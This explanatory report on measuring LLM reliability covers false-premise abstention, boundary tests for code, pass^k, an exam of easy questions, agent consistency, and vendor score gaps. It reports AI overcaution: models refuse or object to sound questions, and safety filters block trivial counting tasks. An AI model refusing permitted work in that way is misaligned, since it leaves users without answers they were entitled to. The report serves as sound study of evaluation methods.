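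A model that declined every question would score 100% on a test made up only of unanswerable ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows how easily a prompt can push a model toward indiscriminate objection. With an ordinary prompt, a Llama model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to challenge premises, it objected to 74% of the false ones but also to 57% of the sound questions, in one case denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it wasn't telling them apart. A test without sound questions would have recorded a large improvement for both models.

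Models' objections to false premises also have to be correct. Llama gave a valid correction, as judged against reference corrections, for only 47% of the false-premise questions. *RPCBench* (2026), a test based on requests for recommendations, gives a response one mark for noticing a faulty premise and up to two more for identifying the cause. A blanket refusal can't earn the additional marks.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports the opposite failure in a small language model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, though it was still useful on ordinary questions, refusing only 0.7% of 150.

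*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, shows how the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions affects a comparison between systems. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never refused outright. On the answerable questions, the second system's average score was 0.141 higher, with a confidence interval above zero. Over all 100 questions, its lead fell to 0.060 and the interval included zero. The second system usually responded that information was missing and then offered something related. Whether it looks cautious or overconfident depends on whether the tester counts such a response as a refusal or an answer.

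It is therefore clearest to report two rates, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines or corrects and the share of sound questions that it wrongly refuses, with hedges counted separately. Artificial Analysis uses a single formula in its Decision Index, which tests models that choose from fixed options and give a probability for each:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability of the chosen answer, and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with full certainty scores 100, and a wrong one given with full certainty scores 0. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 50, so always refusing scores better than being confidently wrong but can't earn a high score.

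### Boundary tests for code

Code has edge cases too, and a program that handles every ordinary input may still fail on them. A tester can check this by running the program. For a function that calculates arrival times, useful tests include a trip of zero minutes, one that ends exactly at midnight, one that lasts 24 hours, and an empty departure time.

In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, and to the similar MBPP. It raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 10 to 784, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). EvalPlus generates new inputs by altering existing ones and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. Newer models pass most of these tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) used a sample of 24 HumanEval problems and found faults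 in 6 of 72 programs by GPT-5.3-Codex and 2 of 72 by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied the idea to real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that each fix affects but the original tests miss. It then wrote wrong fixes that still passed, and more tests to catch them.

The new tests rejected 19.8% of previously successful fixes by 30 coding agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, and 25 fixes that passed it failed when the password was a number.

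Stronger tests can also reject good code. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found that their new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the final results. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the fixes, so most of the rejections don't depend on the corrections. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had also found tests that were too strict. A single benchmark can therefore contain both weak tests, which raise scores, and overly strict tests, which lower them.

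Few of the 100 rejected fixes that the researchers examined by hand contained classic boundary mistakes. Forty-seven had faulty logic, 35 handled the main case but missed others, six broke a boundary condition, and one had an off-by-one error.

Language models are a convenient source of extra tests, but they tend to miss the same unusual inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) checked which boundary values appeared in tests written by four models. The tests covered about 93% of the true/false cases, which are visible in the code, but only 39% of empty inputs, 35% of null (absent) values and 24% of negative numbers. A tester should therefore list the required boundary values first and check that the generated tests include them.

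Tests must also use only inputs that the task allows. If the instructions for the bus function don't mention negative durations, a program shouldn't lose marks for failing to report an error when given one. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems, uses a formal proof to guarantee that its input generators produce only valid inputs, including at the smallest and largest permitted sizes.

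### Moving the options and negating the question

For multiple-choice questions, a tester can change the order of the options or ask the opposite question. Order can matter in longer puzzles too. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) shuffled the clues in family-relationship puzzles, and the accuracy of the open model QwQ 32B fell by 6.7 points. Adding an irrelevant sentence raised accuracy by 2.7 points, but that is only about four puzzles and could easily be chance.

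AA-Symmetry, which makes up 15% of the Decision Index, checks whether a decision stays the same when the tester moves or rewords the options or negates the question. A question scores 0 if the model's preferred option changes. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis converts the probability p of that option to a scale where guessing is 0 and certainty is 1:

adjusted probability = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of options. The question's score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest adjusted probabilities across its forms. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that a bus arrives after midnight. It gives that same outcome 85% when the options are swapped, and 90% when the question asks whether the bus arrives before midnight. With two options, the adjusted values are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that is equally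 sure of the wrong arrival time in every form scores 1, and the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

A low score doesn't show why a model failed. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the judgement, the answer word and the word's printed position vary together in a yes/no question. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may be biased towards the word "no" or towards whichever option comes last. To tell these apart, a tester can print "yes" and "no" in both orders, then replace the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

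## Getting the same easy question right every time

A model can also give different answers to the same question, repeated word for word. Models usually pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A tester therefore has to ask the question several times to measure how reliable the model's answers are.

### What six runs can show

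Suppose a tester asks the question about the 23:40 bus six times, and the model answers 00:30 on five of them. For n runs, of which c are correct, the formulas for pass@k and pass^k are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 4, the formulas work like drawing four cards from six, with one result written on each card. There are 15 possible draws. Only one card has a wrong answer, so every draw contains at least one right answer, and pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 draws leave out the card with the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 1/3. Pass@1 is 5/6, or about 0.83.

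A tester could instead raise 5/6 to the fourth power, which gives 0.48. With so few runs, that shortcut gives too high a result on average, while the card method is right on average if the runs are independent. Six runs still give only a rough estimate for a single question, because pass^4 can take only four values (0, 1/15, 1/3 and 1). The measure becomes useful when averaged over many questions.

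Testers can combine repeated runs with the small changes in wording and detail covered earlier. They write a family of four similar prompts, run each one several times and multiply:

family pass^4 = product of the four pass^4 values

family pass@4 = 1 − product of the four values of (1 − pass@4)

Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 runs, four on each prompt, are correct, and family pass@4 is the chance that at least one is.

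| Correct runs out of six on each prompt | Average pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 95.8% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75.0% | 100% | 0% |

One wrong answer in 24 runs cuts family pass^4 to a third. In the last row, the model fails one of the prompts on every run, but family pass@4 is still 100%. A high family pass@4 therefore doesn't show that a model can solve every prompt in the family.

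### How Google DeepMind chose its easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The team at Google drew up a list of 23 basic skills from social media posts about silly mistakes by leading models. They wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. Each seed had to be simple, relatable and shocking to see a leading model get wrong, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four runs. This left 321 seeds. The team wrote four variants of each seed with changed names, clauses or pictures, and kept only the variants that at least one model failed, by then testing seven models. A variant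 tests the same skill as its seed, but its answer may differ.

The team managed to write a full set of variants for 315 seeds. Four people then tried each of these seeds without calculators, search engines or AI, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. An audit removed another 115 for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and similar faults. The team then dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left 544 prompts, 316 of them with a picture. Google published 112 of the 544 prompts and keeps the other 432 as a private holdout.

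People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds that were kept. That figure is somewhat too high because the same answers were used to choose which seeds to keep.

### The scores

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools and mostly at high reasoning effort. A selection of the results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
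| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model. Opus scored 6.6 points below Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points below it on family pass^4. The 95% intervals on family pass^4 are about ±4 to ±8 points, so Astra's lead over Opus is clear, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain.

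Family pass^4 spreads the scores out without changing the ranking much. Sorting the 18 models by pass@1 instead would swap only two neighbouring pairs. Family pass^4 is useful because it shows how far even a good model is from never failing.

### Why the models failed

On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from prompts that it got right on only some runs. This split varied widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, which implies that it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts every time and was nearly perfect on the rest, so asking it again would hardly ever help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's two scores are 31 points apart, so a second attempt would often give a different answer.

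Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read a sample of the wrong answers and sort them by cause. It attributed 73% of wrong runs to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon sorted the same answers and attributed 72% to perception, and the two models chose the same cause in 84% of cases. People only spot-checked the labels. The share of perception errors also depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which include a picture. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on question families without pictures and 64% to 89% on families with them.

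In 8% of wrong runs, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Small models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the response worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. The table shows family pass^4 at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

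| Model | Maths and symbols, low | Maths and symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% | 75.2% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Across the 18 models, higher effort raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on following strict instructions about wording or format, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. The counting gain is probably small because a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully about the wrong scene. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an exception, gaining almost 20 points on vision. Hydrogen's fall could be partly chance, since there are only 51 vision families. Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly lower overall at its highest setting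 (85.8%) than at low effort (86.8%), despite using more than twelve times as many reasoning tokens.

People and models struggled with different questions. People were right on 84% of the original vision seeds but only 76% of the maths and symbol seeds, while the models did best on maths and worst on vision. People also accepted false premises. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

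### How far to trust the exam

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because every seed and variant had to make an earlier model fail. None of the 18 tested models was among those earlier ones, and 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, but answers from tested models influenced the later audit and the choice of which variant to drop. New models may also share weaknesses with older ones from the same vendor. The seven earlier models included three from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. A question entered the exam if any of them failed it, so the exam probably contains more questions that trouble Gemini and Claude than questions that trouble GPT. That could account for some of OpenAI's lead. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000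 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, so the bias may continue in later versions.

Google also competes with most of the vendors it tested, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro marked every answer. Gemini made most of the pictures too. Even so, OpenAI's models took first and second place and had the best scores on prompts with pictures. The answers are short, which makes them easy to mark. When Claude Fable 5.2 checked the failed answers, it flagged only 3% of the wrong ones as possibly correct, but that check couldn't reveal wrong answers that Gemini had passed. A few faulty prompts would matter most for the top models, which may fail on only a dozen prompts.

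The human baseline covers only the seeds. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs and the other three prompts together for 11. The reviewers were satisfied that its answer was clear, but no panel of people tried it, so it may just be harder. In 83 of the 122 families that at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for half or more of the failed runs. Kelly and colleagues found almost the same range of results when they kept only the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved, but this doesn't show how hard the variants are.

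Refusals count as failures, and only Anthropic's models had any. Vendors' safety filters blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's runs. Counting its refusals and its few cut-off answers as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. Doing the same for every model would swap three neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Refusing to count coffee mugs is a fault, but an automated system can detect a blocked reply and pass the job to a person. It can't do that with a wrong count that looks right, so the two kinds of failure should have separate columns.

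Most uses also don't require 16 correct answers in a row. Someone who asks a chatbot one question needs a high pass@1, and a company that processes thousands of forms needs to know the error rate and which forms cause the errors. If errors were spread evenly, the compounding formula for long tasks would give Astra a 70% chance of getting 16 in a row, and Opus 23%. Both do much better because their failures cluster on certain prompts. By the same formula, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time. Nobody tested people on 16 in a row, but 12 of the 18 models beat 90.8% on pass@1. The exam shows that the best models still make odd mistakes on easy questions, but not that an unaided person would make fewer.

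### Measuring the reliability of agents

Google's exam covers single questions, but agents take many actions to reach a result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defines twelve measures for agents under four headings.

| Property | What the tester does | How the score works |
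|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs every task five times | Compares results, actions and costs between runs |
| Robustness | Adds tool faults, changes data formats, rewords instructions | Accuracy with the change / ordinary accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Asks the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Has an LLM judge look for broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity) |

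The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

Each task's score for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the result is the same every time. In the bus timetable example, the model that always failed the same ten questions would score 1, and the other model would score far less.

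The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 tasks in the τ-bench set because earlier work had found errors in them. Such errors particularly distort measurements of predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

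Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most coped well with tool faults, which the harness injected with a probability of 20%, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right, which someone would need to decide which results to check. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

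Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails most tasks every time scores high.

Even with the temperature at zero, the agents' results varied. Computers round the numbers in a model's calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A small difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the run. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

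Google's exam shows more progress than the Princeton study does. Family pass^4 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 47.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 63.0% for Opus 5.5. The results differ partly because family pass^4 rises whenever a model becomes more accurate, whereas the Princeton scores are meant to exclude accuracy. The newest models in the Princeton study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than most of those in the exam, and agent tasks can go wrong in many more ways than a question about a neon sign. Running the GPT-6 models through the Princeton tests would show whether the recent gains extend to agents. The Princeton study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, so its trend could look different with other benchmarks or harnesses.

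Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work without human review. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its testing guidance. The draft treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

### Different answers on different days

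Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, five models in all according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Daily testing over that period can show whether a chatbot's answers change from one week to the next, which six runs on one afternoon can't. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

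Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. In a few cases the fact checkers found clear inconsistencies, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented old information as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

A chatbot can get a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday even if nothing has changed overnight. One with a constant 99% chance of answering correctly, asked once a day for ten weeks, has about an even chance of being wrong on at least one day. But the vendor may also have updated the model, or the chatbot may have found a different web page. A tester can separate these causes by asking each question several times a day and recording the model version and any sources the chatbot used. If about five out of six runs are right every day, the changes are probably ordinary variation between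 runs, but a drop from six out of six to none probably has another cause.

The right answer can change too. If the bus company moves the 23:40 departure to 23:25, a chatbot that keeps giving the old arrival time is consistent but wrong. Testers who repeat questions over weeks therefore have to keep their answer key up to date and mark each reply against the facts on the day the chatbot gave it.

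## Where vendor scores and independent scores agree and differ

Suppose a vendor reports that its model answered 88% of a set of questions correctly, and an independent tester gets 85%. The vendor may have exaggerated, the two may have tested the model differently, or the gap may be due to chance. Chance is the easiest explanation to check, at least roughly, because that takes only the scores and the number of questions.

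### How far apart two scores have to be

GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 questions. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary from one set of similar questions to another. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 80% to 90%.

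If two models get about 85% on separate sets of 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.6 points. The scores have to be about 7 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

A tester who gives both models the same questions can often compare them better question by question. Suppose one model gets 168 of the 198 questions right and the other gets 158, a gap of 5 points. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can help determine which is better.

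| | Only first model right | Only second model right | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models rarely disagree | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Models often disagree | 30 | 20 | 20% |

The totals are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that one model is better. Release tables give only totals, so outsiders usually can't make this comparison.

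These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. Suppose a tester writes 200 bus questions from 40 timetables, five from each. A model that misreads a timetable will probably get several of its five questions wrong, so the 200 questions provide less evidence than 200 separate ones:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 questions give only as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the standard error for a score of 85% rises from 2.5 to 4.4 points. AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, has 91 tasks, but Artificial Analysis drew them from only four scenarios. A model that does well on those four could do much worse on others.

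### What NIST's mixed models add

The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

The earlier model that got the same 40 of 50 bus questions right on every run has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, with the same interval as before, about 67% to 89%. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the paper, the usual standard error works for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. One model can therefore clearly beat another on a benchmark while it remains uncertain which would do better on new questions.

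To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. A simple version is:

logit(probability of a right answer) = model's ability − question's difficulty

The calculation estimates an ability for each model and treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a wider population. Results from many models help to show how hard each question is. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, this method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from a simple average, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions about the questions, and the tester can check only some of them.

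The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. A user could therefore find out which tables cause trouble, but would need to check the logic answers more often.

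The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models.

### Eight vendors' scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared vendors' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a z-score, and calculated a p-value from that.

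| Model | Vendor | Epoch | Gap | Epoch's standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
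| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. The results rule out gross exaggeration on this test but are compatible with small, regular exaggeration. Six of the eight vendor scores were higher than Epoch's. A split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that figure, six of seven vendor scores were higher and the average excess was 1.1 points.

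With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap between vendor and independent scores had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. No vendor score exceeded the independent score by more than 2.8 points, but this comparison could have missed a vendor score inflated by 3 points.

Most of Epoch's standard errors are close to what the formula gives for a sample of 198 questions. But the vendors and Epoch used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap between their scores. This comparison concerns accuracy on the benchmark itself, so both sides could have detected a much smaller gap by repeating the test many times on the same questions.

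A gap of 3 points matters when the leading models score close together. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, six models from three vendors all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Vendor and independent scores should also agree fairly easily on this test, because its multiple-choice questions leave less room for differences in tools or memory.

### Newer scores on longer tasks

A more recent comparison uses two harder tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, in which models use tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's launch page and Artificial Analysis' results for version 4.3 of its index both include these tests. For AutomationBench, the table shows the share of tasks that a model completed in full.

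| Test and model | OpenAI's page | Artificial Analysis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | −1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | −2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | +3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | +3.6 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% | −0.2 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% | −0.7 |
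| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 28.3% | −1.4 |

On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI reported slightly lower scores for its own models than Artificial Analysis did, and higher scores for Anthropic's. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis let a weaker model take over when Fable's safety filters intervened, which may have lowered Fable's score. Some of OpenAI's figures for rivals may come from public leaderboards, so the seven comparisons may not all be independent. Even so, the scores show no sign that OpenAI favored its own models.

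In its November table, Anthropic reported a score of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, higher than the 64.6% on OpenAI's own page and the 63% from Artificial Analysis (2026).

### Five causes of a gap

When a gap is too large to ignore, a tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Example with the bus questions | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | The vendor tested a version it never released | Test the exact version that customers get |
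| Different set-up | The vendor gave the model a calculator | Run the released model in both set-ups |
| Different questions | The vendor used an older set | Compare scores on the questions both sets share |
| Selection | The vendor ran the test ten times and published the best result | Find out how many results there were |
| Chance | Each side ran the test once | Repeat both tests |

Several causes can operate at once, and a vendor may disclose only some of them.

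### Llama 4: a different model

LMArena is a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce an Elo rating for each model. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there, but Meta had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when it was added.

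BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a model version different from the one it released. Meta denied artificially boosting the results. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

The votes were real, but they were for an experimental version that customers couldn't get, so an audit of the vote counting wouldn't have found the problem. Llama 4 Maverick also had the largest excess of vendor score over independent score in Epoch's GPQA comparison, but 2.8 points is too little to show that Meta did anything similar there.

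### o3 on FrontierMath: several causes at once

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on Epoch's FrontierMath. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The two tests used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. But if the two sets were equally hard, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap.

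Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power per problem, and that the change in problems might also have contributed. The released model was also different, as ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 before its release, said OpenAI had since tuned it for chat and product use. Nobody published a run that changed only one of these factors, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 15 points each caused.

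OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. BusinessGhana reported that critics faulted Epoch for not disclosing this until after the o3 announcement, and that many of the academics who contributed to FrontierMath hadn't known OpenAI was involved. The funding gave people a reason to distrust the higher score, but it doesn't explain the gap, because the lower score came from Epoch, which had received the funding.

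### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: a different set-up

A case from September 2026 is much clearer, because one tester ran the same model in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only what it writes in its notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

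| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness, and the run cost slightly less.

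OpenAI's launch page listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. This reduces Astra's lead over Sol from 92 points to 55. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the unequal comparison.

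Sol would also have done better in OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If the settings tripled Sol's 7.8%, it would score about 23%, and Astra would lead by about 77 points in that harness. Astra is also not the only model to reach a very high score. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by the chip company Nvidia.

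Both of Astra's scores are real, and ARC Prize now publishes both. The standard harness suits a controlled comparison because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The adapter shows more of what Astra can do, using features that any developer can turn on. The adapter runs also finished faster and used about half as many tokens on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

### Choosing the best of many results

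A vendor can also raise a published score by testing several versions or settings and reporting the best one. In 2025 Singh and colleagues, some of them from the AI company Cohere, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and argued that large vendors could use such testing to publish only their best results.

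LMArena replied that the study contained errors. It said that any vendor could submit models for private testing, that one vendor submitting more than another wasn't unfair treatment, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use.

Whether the practice misleads readers depends on why the chosen variant came first. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 8 Elo points. The highest rating will be about 16 points too high on average. If LMArena collects new votes after the release, the excess will shrink, because the variant wasn't chosen using those votes. If one variant is better at pleasing voters, it will keep its lead. But readers still won't know that the vendor made 27 attempts to optimise for those voters, and the gain may not carry over to other work. Equal access to private testing doesn't fully solve this, because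 small companies can't afford to train as many variants.

BusinessGhana's article also mentions that xAI faced accusations of publishing misleading charts for its Grok 3 model. The charts included a Grok score based on its most common answer in 64 attempts but left out the corresponding score for a rival OpenAI model. This omission changed the comparison even though the numbers shown were accurate.

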